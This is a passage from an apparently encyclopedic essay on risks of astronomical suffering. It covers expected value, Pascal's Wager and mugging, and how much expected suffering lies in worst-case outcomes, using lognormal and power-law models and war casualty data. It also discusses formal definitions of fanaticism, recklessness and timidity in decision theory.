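# Small Risks of Astronomical Suffering: Tail Dominance and Pascalian Fanaticism

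## Suffering risks, expected value and Pascal's problem

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering that has occurred on Earth. Some philosophers, researchers and charities argue that preventing such catastrophes deserves priority even if they are unlikely, because the worst outcomes may account for most of the expected future suffering. Critics reply that this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. If a small chance of a vast harm can outweigh a smaller but certain harm, then so can an even smaller chance of an even larger harm, and anyone could determine what others should do by claiming that enough is at stake. Decision theorists use the term "fanaticism" for the extreme view that any probability, however small, can outweigh any certain outcome if the stakes are high enough. The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed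 stranger persuades a careful reasoner to hand over a wallet by claiming that something enormously important depends on it.

### What counts as a suffering risk

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines suffering risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", and most later writers repeat this definition. "Significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that present actions could affect. Max Daniel gave a simpler definition in his 2017 talk *S-risks*, also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which requires the suffering to be severe, cosmic in extent, and far greater in total than all suffering on Earth so far.

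The two wordings can classify the same event differently. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that the future will hold ten billion times as much suffering as Earth's whole history, and that otherwise it will hold about as much as history did. Expected future suffering is then roughly a hundred million times the historical total. An event that caused a thousand times the historical total would easily qualify under Daniel's wording, but it would be negligible under the other because it amounts to only about a hundred-thousandth of expected future suffering. Daniel's wording is also easier to apply, since it doesn't require a forecast of the entire future.

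Either way, the bar is very high, since an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, as Baumann (2018) explains in *A typology of s-risks*. Even farming falls short, though farms were killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to DiGiovanni (2023) in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

Suffering risks also differ from extinction risks, since an empty universe contains no suffering. A future can contain an s-risk and still be very good in many people's view. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or one miserable life for every ten billion happy lives. This still counts as an s-risk because the definition depends on the amount of suffering, regardless of how much happiness there is.

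Baumann sorts the scenarios by how the suffering would come about. In an agential s-risk, someone wants to cause harm, for instance a sadistic dictator whose technology allows cruelty on a scale no past tyrant could reach. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product. For example, an advanced AI system might simulate huge numbers of minds to predict what other agents will do, and those minds might be able to suffer. A natural s-risk can arise without a powerful agent. If animals on many planets suffered from hunger, disease and predation as wild animals do on Earth, the total would be astronomical. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, partly because nobody has observed life elsewhere. Daniel thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the overall concern, which would make incidental s-risks and suffering that arises out of conflict the main worry.

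Baumann presents these examples as informed guesses and adds that together they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, the rest being scenarios no one has yet conceived. This is candid, but it makes the subject harder to argue about, because it is equally difficult to defend or dispute a probability for a scenario nobody can describe.

### Expected value

Anyone who wants to compare an unlikely catastrophe with a smaller but likelier harm needs to put the two on one scale. Decision theorists start with outcomes, the various ways in which things might turn out. A value function assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it is. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and each option open to a person amounts to a prospect. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

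EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, illustrates this with two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. A saves 1 life in expectation and B saves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so anyone who maximises expected value and values each life equally gives to B. Most people can at least see the appeal of B at 1%, though many donors would feel differently if it failed 999 times in 1,000.

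The calculation works the same way for harms. Suppose a clinic will certainly prevent 1,000 years of severe pain, while a research project would lower the probability of a catastrophe containing a trillion years of severe pain from three in a million to two in a million. The project prevents a million years of pain in expectation, a thousand times as much as the clinic, but it has only a one-in-a-million chance of making any difference. That chance depends on how much the project changes the catastrophe's probability, so even if the catastrophe were fairly likely, a project that barely changed its probability would still be very unlikely to help.

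Much of the ethical judgment is in the choice of value function. The example above assumed that a trillion years of pain are exactly a billion times as bad as a thousand years. That value function is unbounded, meaning that badness rises in proportion to suffering without limit. Someone could instead hold that badness levels off, and on that view the clinic might have a higher expected value than the research project. Expected value theory does not settle which function is right.

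With an unbounded function, though, the charity example can continue indefinitely. Charity C offers a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people, which again comes to ten lives in expectation. Charity Z offers a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. Its expected value is still ten, so it still beats A, but a donor who chooses Z lets one person die for certain and will almost surely save no one.

### The Wager and the mugging

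These puzzles descend from an argument by the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal. In *Pensées*, Pascal wrote that reason cannot settle whether God exists, yet everyone must bet one way or the other. Whoever bets on God and is right gains an infinitely happy life, and the stake is finite, so Pascal concluded that "there is no time to hesitate, you must give all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives a modern reconstruction, in which p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the finite values of the other outcomes. Betting on God has expected value ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. Betting against has expected value f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. Betting on God therefore has the higher expected value, however small p is.

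Pascal's Wager gets its force from an infinite reward, but that reward is also its most vulnerable point. Other gods might offer infinite rewards too; as Diderot remarked, an imam could reason in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes an objection from Duff and Hájek. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on God halves the chance of the infinite reward, but the expected value is still infinite. Ignoring the question also has infinite expected value, because someone who does so has some small chance of becoming a believer anyway. If every option has infinite expected value, the calculation doesn't favour any of them. A critic of the Wager can therefore hope that the problem is limited to infinite values and that expected value reasoning works well for finite ones.

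Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named the problem of Pascal's mugging in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), the version philosophers usually cite, is a short dialogue in which the stranger promises a benefit instead. Pascal's wallet holds ten livres, worth about one happy day to him. The mugger claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has such powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for the wallet. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, while the wallet is worth only one. Pascal can find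 no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

Every payoff in Bostrom's dialogue is finite, and the mugger insists that "my powers are strictly finite". Some retellings add an infinite payoff (in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, the stranger promises an infinite amount of money), but this makes the puzzle look easier to dismiss than it is. The mugger only needs a payoff that grows faster than Pascal's confidence shrinks. At first, Pascal allows perhaps one chance in a thousand that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents, but gives a much lower chance to a repayment of two thousand times, so the bigger offer gains the mugger nothing. Later, the mugger asks for a single probability that he would keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Once Pascal names one, the mugger can promise more without lowering the probability.

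Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that Pascal could have escaped by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. Solomonoff induction, a well-known formal method for assigning probabilities, halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. But a short program can describe an enormous number. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Adding another arrow lengthens the description by only a few bits, so it cuts the probability by a modest factor while multiplying the number of victims by a far larger one. A reasoner using this method would assign lower probabilities to bigger threats, as seems sensible, but would still give in to them.

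### Why reducing suffering leads into this territory

In ordinary life, very small probabilities seldom come with stakes large enough to matter, but people who prioritize reducing suffering run into such cases much sooner.

Their moral outlook is often called suffering-focused ethics. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, use the term for views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering. Strong negative utilitarians hold that the only aim is to minimise suffering. Weaker versions also value happiness but generally rank it below the relief of suffering, and some versions are about duties, rights or character as much as consequences. None of these views requires people to base decisions on tiny probabilities, and someone who holds one could spend a lifetime working in palliative care.

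The step towards s-risks needs further premises, which DiGiovanni lists: that the long-term future matters greatly and present people can influence it, that preventing intense suffering is among the top priorities, and that the most effective way to do so is to steer away from the worst plausible outcomes. Someone who accepts all of this has to compare scenarios centuries or more away, with no track record and little prospect of feedback. The populations involved could be astronomical, particularly if digital minds are possible and can suffer. The probabilities are mostly judgement calls about technologies that do not exist yet. An error of a factor of a thousand would be hard to notice, and the stakes are so large that the scenario might dominate the calculation even after such an error.

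In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent put the chance of AI systems capable of suffering at 0.0001%, or one in a million, but added that such systems might suffer many orders of magnitude more than all factory-farmed animals ever have. If "many orders of magnitude" means a billion times, the expected harm is a thousand times the harm of all factory farming to date. If the probability were one in a trillion, the expected harm would be a thousandth of it. The practical conclusion depends on which probability is right, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish them.

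The problem also arises without a magician. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves Bostrom's dialogue to a quiet pub, where a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The stranger's case rests on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the realistic thought that an everyday action has some infinitesimal chance of affecting it.

Classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering alike, also have reason to prevent astronomical suffering, as Baumann (2017) points out in *S-risk FAQ*, although many of them think it more important to ensure that humanity survives to have a large future. Baumann reports Althaus's way of framing the disagreement, which multiplies the weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness by the ratio of suffering to happiness that the person expects in the future. If someone counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness and expects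 one unit of suffering for every hundred units of happiness, the product is 0.1, so the expected happiness still outweighs the suffering and this person has reason to favour survival. With a weight of 1,000, the product is 10, and preventing astronomical suffering plausibly takes priority instead. But hopes for a vast happy future also involve long time spans, huge populations and speculative technology, so the Pascalian worry applies to both camps.

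Advocates of work on s-risks reject the comparison. "This is not Pascal's wager!" Daniel told his audience, arguing that worries about s-risks draw on scientific theories and knowledge of the world, and that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that many independent routes lead to astronomical suffering, so it may be reasonably likely that at least one occurs even if each alone is not. If these claims about probability are right, they answer much of the objection. But they are strongest for s-risks as a broad category. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and the case for giving s-risks priority depends largely on the worst ones. Moreover, a single donor or researcher can shift any of these probabilities only slightly.

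A town that builds a wall against a thousand-year flood is acting on a small probability, and few people would call it fanatical. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, Pascal also acts on a small probability when he hands his wallet to a mugger who promises him an enormous reward, yet almost everyone thinks he goes wrong somewhere. Both decisions could be defended by appeal to expected value. Work on suffering risks resembles the flood wall in some respects and the mugging in others. Whether it is ordinary prudence or fanaticism may depend on which resemblance matters more in a given scenario.

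## How much expected suffering lies in the worst outcomes

Whether concern for worst cases looks more like ordinary prudence or Pascalian fanaticism depends partly on how expected suffering is distributed over possible futures. If most of it lies in the worst 1% of futures, people who focus on them are acting on probabilities that engineers and insurers deal with routinely. They are much closer to paying Pascal's mugger if most of it lies in the worst one in a billion. Tail dominance is the claim that a small, very bad part of the probability distribution holds most of the expected suffering. Tobias Baumann discusses it in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, where he calls it the "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis".

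### Measuring the concentration

Let S be the amount of suffering in a future, and E(S) its expected value. Suppose we rank the possible futures from worst to least bad and take them in order until their probabilities add up to some fraction α. Let S_α be the sum of the suffering in each of these futures multiplied by its probability. The share of expected suffering due to the worst fraction α is then S_α / E(S). Baumann suggests that tail dominance might mean that the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than 50% of expected suffering, or the worst 5% for more than 80%, but admits that any such threshold is arbitrary.

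He also offers the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

G = (2 / E(S)) × ∫₀¹ S_α dα − 1

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and approaches 1 as a tiny fraction of futures comes to contain nearly all of it. Baumann's example threshold is 0.75, somewhat above the estimates he gives for global income, which range from 0.61 to 0.68.

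The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone has 1% credence that the universe contains a million times as many inhabited worlds as it otherwise would, all with similar histories. The vast-universe futures then hold 99.99% of expected suffering, but this apparent tail dominance doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Baumann therefore distinguishes suffering ex post, the amount that each complete future turns out to contain, from suffering ex ante. To measure suffering ex ante, he considers possible states of the world at some later point, such as when civilisation has settled into a steady state. Each state includes which values are powerful and how well the main actors cooperate. He assigns it the suffering we would expect from it today, given our uncertainty about cosmology and similar questions.

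In the example, suppose that a hostile world and a cooperative one are equally likely, and that the hostile one would contain three times as much suffering whatever the size of the universe. If we average over the possible sizes, the hostile world accounts for 75% of expected suffering and the cooperative one for 25%, and the extreme tail disappears. This averaging leaves the total unchanged and can never make the distribution more unequal. But it loses information, so anyone considering an action that would help only in a vast universe still has to look at the vast-universe futures separately.

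### How wide a spread makes the tail Pascalian

Baumann thinks it plausible that future suffering is roughly the product of many independent factors. The logarithm of such a product is a sum of independent terms, which tends towards a normal distribution, so the product tends towards a lognormal distribution. Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of suffering. An outcome one standard deviation worse than the median contains e^σ times as much suffering, which is 7.4 times as much at σ = 2 and about 400 times at σ = 6.

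The shares follow from a short calculation. Write S as e^(μ + σZ), where Z has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Weighting every outcome by the suffering in it produces another bell curve for Z, with the same width but centred on σ instead of 0. The worst fraction α therefore holds

Φ(σ − z)

of the total, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value that it exceeds with probability α. For the worst 1%, z is 2.33. Setting z equal to σ gives a share of exactly one half, so half of all expected suffering lies in outcomes with a combined probability of 1 − Φ(σ).

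| σ | Gini coefficient | Share held by the worst 1% | Combined probability of the outcomes holding half | Where that half begins, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 16% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 2.3% | 55 times |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 0.13% | 8,100 times |
| 4 | 0.995 | 95% | 0.003% | 9 million times |
| 6 | 0.99998 | 99.99% | about one in a billion | 4 × 10¹⁵ times |

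At σ = 3, the outcomes that hold half of expected suffering are about as likely as a thousand-year flood in any given year. At a σ of about 8.2, their probability falls to the one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal allows the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue. No sharp line separates these cases, but most people would probably start to feel uneasy somewhere between 4 and 6. A particular donor's chance of preventing one of these outcomes is lower still.

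A lognormal distribution meets Baumann's 1% criterion once σ exceeds 2.33 and his 5% criterion once σ exceeds about 2.49. It meets his looser Gini criterion at σ = 1.63, where the worst 1% of outcomes hold only about a quarter of the expected suffering. The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to when the tail becomes Pascalian, because between σ = 4 and σ = 6 it rises by less than 0.005, while the probability of the worst outcomes that hold half the expected suffering falls by a factor of about 30,000.

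Surprisingly little uncertainty is enough to reach the lower rows of the table. Suppose total suffering is the number of minds multiplied by how long and how intensely they suffer, and the three estimates are independent, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The variances of their logarithms add, so σ is √3 × ln 10, or about 4. With seven such factors, σ is about 6.1, and half of expected suffering lies in outcomes with a combined probability below one in a billion.

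However, that last figure depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where a product of only a few factors least resembles a lognormal distribution. Suppose instead that each of the seven factors is equally likely to be ten times its central value or a tenth of it. σ is still 6.1, but the worst outcome, in which every factor is ten times its central value, has a probability of 1 in 128 and accounts for 93% of expected suffering. Planning around that outcome would not be Pascalian. People who agree about σ can therefore still disagree about whether the worst cases deserve attention, because they disagree about the shape of a tail that nobody has observed.

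### Power laws and the evidence from wars

A Pareto distribution, or power law, has a heavier tail than any lognormal. The probability that suffering exceeds an amount s is (m/s)^k, where m is the minimum and k is the Pareto index. If k is above 1, the worst fraction α of outcomes holds α^(1 − 1/k) of the total suffering, and half the total lies in the worst 2^(−k/(k − 1)) of outcomes. That fraction is 12.5% at k = 1.5, 1.6% at k = 1.2, 0.05% at k = 1.1 and one in two million at k = 1.05, so when k is near 1, a small error in it changes the fraction greatly. The Gini coefficient, 1/(2k − 1), is again a poor guide to how rare these outcomes are. At k = 1.1 it is 0.83, almost the same as for a lognormal with σ = 2, though the outcomes that hold half the suffering are nearly fifty times less likely.

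When the tail index k is 1, suffering is exactly a tenth as likely to exceed a level ten times as high. Each order of magnitude therefore adds the same amount to expected suffering, so the mean is infinite, as it is for any lower k. The worst 1% of outcomes then has no definite share of expected suffering, because any tail, however improbable, contributes an infinite amount, while everything outside it contributes a finite amount. A physical limit on suffering would make the mean finite, but that share would then depend on the limit. When k is two-thirds, about half of expected suffering comes from outcomes within a factor of eight of the maximum, wherever the maximum is. Those outcomes have a combined probability of about 0.03% if the maximum is a million times the minimum, and about three in a hundred million if it is a trillion times the minimum.

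The tail index for wars is roughly two-thirds. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) analysed 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each, and found a tail so heavy that the mean appeared to be infinite. The true mean must be finite, because a war cannot kill more people than exist. To account for this limit, they transformed the data to remove the ceiling, fitted the tail, and converted the result back into a "shadow mean". For conflicts with at least 145,000 casualties, after scaling to today's population, the shadow mean was about 37 million, compared with a simple average of 18 million for the recorded conflicts. The tail remained heavy when they repeatedly deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random.

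*Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives a range for whole wars that corresponds to a tail index of 0.5 to 0.7. For events within a single war, the typical index is about 1.5, which implies a finite mean and a much less dominant tail. How much the tail dominates therefore depends on whether one counts whole wars or the events within them, even when the fighting is the same.

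If war deaths follow a power law with an index of two-thirds and a simple cut-off at a world population of 7.2 billion, about half of expected war deaths come from wars that would kill more than 900 million people. The Second World War, the deadliest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, killed about 73 million. The historical record can support the claim that large wars matter more than their frequency suggests, but it contains no wars large enough to confirm that the same curve continues for another factor of ten. Other heavy-tailed curves also fit the recorded wars about as well as a power law does.

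### Baumann's moderate conclusion

Wars are Baumann's strongest example. Researchers often model natural disasters with heavy-tailed distributions too, though he observes that few people worry about the most extreme conceivable ones, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. He finds it unclear whether the worst crimes cause most of the harm from crime, and notes that police forces spend a significant part of their budgets on them, though far from all. Police budgets are weaker evidence, since they reflect politics and what the police can do about a crime as well as how much harm it causes.

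Baumann regards present-day suffering caused by humans as the closest comparison, and thinks it does not really support tail dominance. Fishing, insect farming and incidental harm to animals could cause as much suffering as factory farming, which may seem to be the largest source. He acknowledges that this comparison concerns sources of suffering within one world, whereas tail dominance concerns possible worlds. He expects the two to be correlated, because today's sources are scenarios that came true. Even so, a world could contain many comparable sources of suffering and still be one of the worst possible worlds.

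The future might be more extreme than these examples. Most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so some outcomes could be many orders of magnitude worse. People have also described specific ways extreme suffering could come about, such as large-scale threats. Baumann finds neither point very convincing. He replies that war casualties also span many orders of magnitude, that anyone carrying out large-scale threats is very unlikely, and that people can invent supercatastrophes in other fields as well. He doubts that suffering, measured ex ante, clearly spans more than about six orders of magnitude.

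That limit rules out the truly Pascalian cases but still leaves a good deal of tail dominance. If the six orders of magnitude cover the middle 95% of a lognormal distribution, σ is about 3.5. The worst 1% of outcomes then account for 88% of expected suffering, and half of all expected suffering comes from outcomes with a combined probability of about 1 in 5,000. If the six orders of magnitude cover the middle 99.7% instead, σ is 2.3 and the worst 1% account for just under half of expected suffering.

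Baumann concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He thinks tail dominance is more likely to hold for suffering ex post than ex ante. He also points out that tail dominance, even if true, would not settle priorities, since the worst futures may be so bad because little can be done about them. Decisions should depend on how much suffering an extra effort would prevent, summed over all scenarios.

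### Fat tails can be wide

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Magnus Vinding accepts for the sake of argument that future suffering has a fat-tailed distribution, but argues that it doesn't follow that most expected suffering comes from "a few rare scenarios". By his figures, the top 1% of earners in the United States received only about 6% of total income in 2019, and the top 20% received roughly half. Wealth was much more concentrated. In 2007 the richest 1% owned 35%, the next 4% owned 27%, and the bottom 60% owned less than 5%. Someone taxing wealth could reasonably ignore the bottom 60%, and by the same logic people trying to reduce suffering could pay less attention to the mildest scenarios, but that wouldn't justify concentrating on one or two of the worst.

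A small fraction can also contain a lot of variety. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, are more than three million people who made their money in many industries. Vinding's most extreme example is word frequency. In the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English texts, "the" accounts for about 7% of all words and "of" for 3.5%, and just 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half the text. A programme that tried to prevent 135 kinds of catastrophe would address a small fraction of everything that could go wrong, but it would still be broad. Vinding takes this as one reason to give broad strategies considerable weight.

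This works well against anyone who moves straight from a power law to a favourite scenario, but it is less relevant to whether the tail is Pascalian. The wealth figures closely match a lognormal distribution with σ of about 1.9, at which the top 2.6% hold half the total. The word figures correspond to a σ of about 2.8. Both are well below the spreads at which the probabilities become troubling. And 1 − Φ(σ) is the combined probability of everything in the worst part of the distribution, so finding that this part contains 135 scenarios instead of one would not make it any likelier.

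### Whether uncertainty about models raises or lowers the stakes

All of these calculations assume a known distribution, but nobody knows the distribution of future suffering. Some argue that accounting for this uncertainty makes the tail fatter. Suppose the best estimate of the number of future victims is 10²⁰, but 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ seem equally likely. The average of those two is about 5 × 10²⁰, five times the best estimate. Errors that are symmetrical in orders of magnitude raise the expected value, and larger errors raise it more. The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median, or about 7 times at σ = 2 and 66 million times at σ = 6.

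Uncertainty about σ itself has an even stronger effect. Suppose someone is 99% confident that σ is 2 and gives 1% credence to σ = 6, with the same median in both cases. The σ = 6 model then accounts for more than 99.99% of expected suffering, and half of it lies in outcomes with a combined probability of about one in a hundred billion. Under an unbounded value function, believing that the spread is moderate therefore gives little protection against Pascalian conclusions unless one is nearly certain that it is not much wider.

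The philosopher David Thorstad argues, by contrast, that careful modelling reduces astronomical stakes. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines estimates of how many future lives depend on avoiding human extinction. One of Bostrom's scenarios has a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ future lives, assuming humanity avoids extinction throughout. With a constant extinction risk of 1% per century, the expected number falls to about 10¹¹, and with a risk of 20% it falls to 4 billion. Population also may not stay near the limit of what resources allow. Thorstad cites a projection in which falling fertility leaves only twenty to thirty billion people still to be born. In a model of expansion across the galaxy, slowing the assumed speed of settlement twentyfold reduced a project's value from matching that of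 global health spending to a five-hundredth of it.

Thorstad writes about lives lost to extinction, but much of the argument also applies to suffering, since a civilisation that dies out early or never leaves Earth has less opportunity to cause astronomical suffering. It does not apply fully, though, because Thorstad leaves digital minds out of the population estimates, and they feature in many s-risk scenarios. A world that locks in vast suffering might also be unusually stable, in which case an average extinction risk would not apply to it.

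More generally, lower central estimates do not necessarily lower the average much. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* includes a simple model in which the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r times the value of one century, where r is the extinction risk per century. If suffering per century is constant, expected suffering follows the same formula. A 20% risk gives 4 centuries' worth of suffering, and a 0.1% risk gives 999. Someone who gives 99% credence to the higher risk and 1% to the lower should expect about 14 centuries' worth, 72% of it from the less likely hypothesis. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that the long-lived future may not be so unlikely, quoting Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of humanity surviving a full billion years either very high or very low.

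The expected total therefore depends heavily on how quickly credence falls as possible suffering increases. If each tenfold increase in suffering makes a model more than ten times less credible, the extreme models contribute less and less, and Thorstad's corrections carry over to the expected total, but if credence falls more slowly, the most extreme models still dominate. This rate plays the same role for beliefs about models as the Pareto index does for wars, but there is no data set from which to estimate it. For models that deserve a credence of one in a trillion or less, probably no one's judgement is good enough to tell whether credence falls faster or slower than the threshold.

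Uncertainty can also narrow the gap between scenarios without reducing the total. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact* compares an intervention that seems to help a billion beings with one that seems to help a thousand. If there is a 10% chance that the second also helps a billion, its expected impact is about a hundred million, and the gap shrinks from a factor of a million to a factor of ten. The gap would also be a factor of ten if the first intervention seemed to help 10⁵⁰ beings and there was a 10% chance that the second did too. Applied to futures, this suggests that ordinary-looking ones may hold more of the expected suffering than they seem to, for example because we are wrong about which beings can suffer. However, the size of this effect depends on the 10% figure. At a credence of one in a million, the gap would still be roughly a factor of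 a million, so the argument needs a positive case that ordinary-looking futures could contain astronomical suffering.

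## What makes concern for a small risk fanatical

The distribution of future suffering determines how improbable the worst outcomes are, but whether prioritizing them is fanatical also depends on the reasoning behind it. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, gives an everyday example. Kayla has a minor cough that is very likely an allergy, with a small chance of being COVID-19. Her grandfather will be at her mother's birthday party, so she stays home, which disappoints her mother and very probably does no good.

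Few people would call Kayla a fanatic. To decide to stay home, she only needs to think that this particular chance of infecting her grandfather outweighs her mother's disappointment. She would presumably go to the party if the chance were one in a trillion. She needn't believe that some worse disease would be a reason to stay home even at those odds.

### Fanaticism, anti-fanaticism and permissivism

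Negative fanaticism makes a claim about every probability. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives an exact version called Narrow Negative Fanaticism. Let ⟨o⁻⟩ be the certainty of a bad outcome o⁻. Let ⟨o\*⁻, p, o⁺⟩ be a gamble that leads to a terrible outcome o\*⁻ with probability p and otherwise to a good outcome o⁺. The sign ≻ means that a person strictly prefers what stands on the left. The thesis is that rationality requires the following of everyone:

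For any outcome o⁺, any worse outcome o⁻ and any probability p > 0, there is an outcome o\*⁻ so bad that getting o⁻ for certain is better than any gamble that gives o\*⁻ with probability p or higher and o⁺ otherwise. In symbols, ⟨o⁻⟩ ≻ ⟨o\*⁻, p′, o⁺⟩ for all p′ ≥ p.

Suppose the bad outcome is a thousand years of severe suffering, spread over many people, and the good outcome is no suffering. For some large enough N, someone who satisfies the condition would choose the thousand years for certain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of N years. Some N would still be large enough if we lowered the chance to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or raised the certain harm to a billion years.

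Narrow Negative Anti-Fanaticism is the contrary requirement:

For some outcome, some worse outcome and some probability above zero, a gamble that risks a catastrophe with that probability or less, and otherwise gives the better outcome, is better than getting the worse outcome for certain. This holds however bad the catastrophe is.

Fanaticism is the view that for every certain harm and every probability, however small, some catastrophe is bad enough that a rational person would accept the certain harm to avoid that chance of the catastrophe. Anti-fanatics deny this. They think that for at least one certain harm and one probability, a rational person would run the risk however bad the catastrophe. Someone might, for example, prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of any amount of suffering to a thousand years of it for certain. Since an anti-fanatic needs only one such combination, they may still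 take many one-in-a-million risks very seriously.

Both theses could be false, because rationality may require neither kind of preference. Tarsney calls this view permissivism. On one version, a person who accepts the thousand years and a person who runs the risk can both be rational. On another, a rational person may have no preference between the two options, without regarding them as equally good. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) defends an intermediate view that allows a range of attitudes but rules out the most sweeping forms of both fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. So an argument against fanaticism is not necessarily an argument for ignoring tiny risks.

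### Recklessness and timidity

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a different pair of terms. It defines them for benefits and obtains the negative versions by swapping "good" with "bad" and "better" with "worse". A theory is negatively reckless if, for any number x of years of suffering and any probability p above zero, it ranks x years for certain as better than a probability p of some larger, finite number of years. This is nearly the same as negative fanaticism. The main difference is that recklessness is a property of theories about how good prospects are, whereas Tarsney's thesis is about which preferences rationality requires.

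Negative timidity concerns choices between harms with nearly equal probabilities. Suppose one option carries a 50% chance of a thousand years of suffering and the other a 49.9% chance of a trillion years. Most people would accept the extra tenth of a percentage point to make the possible harm a billion times smaller. A negatively timid theory does not always favor this kind of trade. However strictly we define a "slight" difference in probability, there is some number of years x, and some probability p slightly higher than q, such that x years with probability p is no better than y years with probability q, however large y is. In such cases, the theory would allow someone to risk any amount of additional suffering to make suffering very slightly less likely.

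Despite its name, timidity here permits accepting a far worse catastrophe. It differs from anti-fanaticism, which compares a certainty with a remote risk, but the two are connected because Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

### Tail dominance is a different kind of claim

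Tail dominance is a claim about the probability distribution we assign to future suffering, and better evidence about technology, politics or the sentience of digital minds could show that it is false. Negative fanaticism is a claim about how to weigh any distribution, so no forecast could confirm or refute it.

A planner can easily accept tail dominance without being fanatical. If suffering follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 3, the worst 1% of outcomes account for 75% of expected suffering. A rule of ignoring the very worst outcomes, those with a combined probability of one in a million, excludes only about 4% of expected suffering, and the rest of the worst 1% still accounts for about 74% of what remains. The planner can therefore follow this rule and still concentrate on the tail. At σ = 6, the same rule would exclude 89% of expected suffering, and a planner who wanted to prioritise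 the worst cases because of the excluded part would have to give up the rule.

Someone can also be a fanatic when tail risks don't dominate expected suffering. Suppose future suffering follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a tenth of its mean. The worst 1% of outcomes would account for only about 1.3% of expected suffering. A negative fanatic could accept this forecast and work only on ordinary, likely harms, while still believing that a sufficiently bad remote risk would take precedence if there were one.

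In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann says that the answer to the title question determines how far we accept "Pascalian" wagers about the future. This is true only for people who already give tiny probabilities their full weight. Baumann also notes, crediting Vinding, that someone can accept tail dominance and still reject wagers on particular scenarios, because such wagers often overlook unknown ways the future could go very badly.

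### Two risks with the same expected suffering

Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10¹² years of severe suffering, and another has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of causing 10²⁹ years. Each causes a billion years in expectation. Anyone who maximises expected value and counts every additional year of suffering as equally bad, without limit, must regard them as equally important. But there are good reasons to treat them differently in practice.

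One reason is that a probability as small as 10⁻²⁰ can't be checked against a record of comparable cases. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, a record of 10,000 cases should contain about ten disasters, so a badly wrong estimate would probably show up. But if something with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of happening had been tried once every second since the Big Bang, the odds would still be more than 200 to 1 against its having happened even once.

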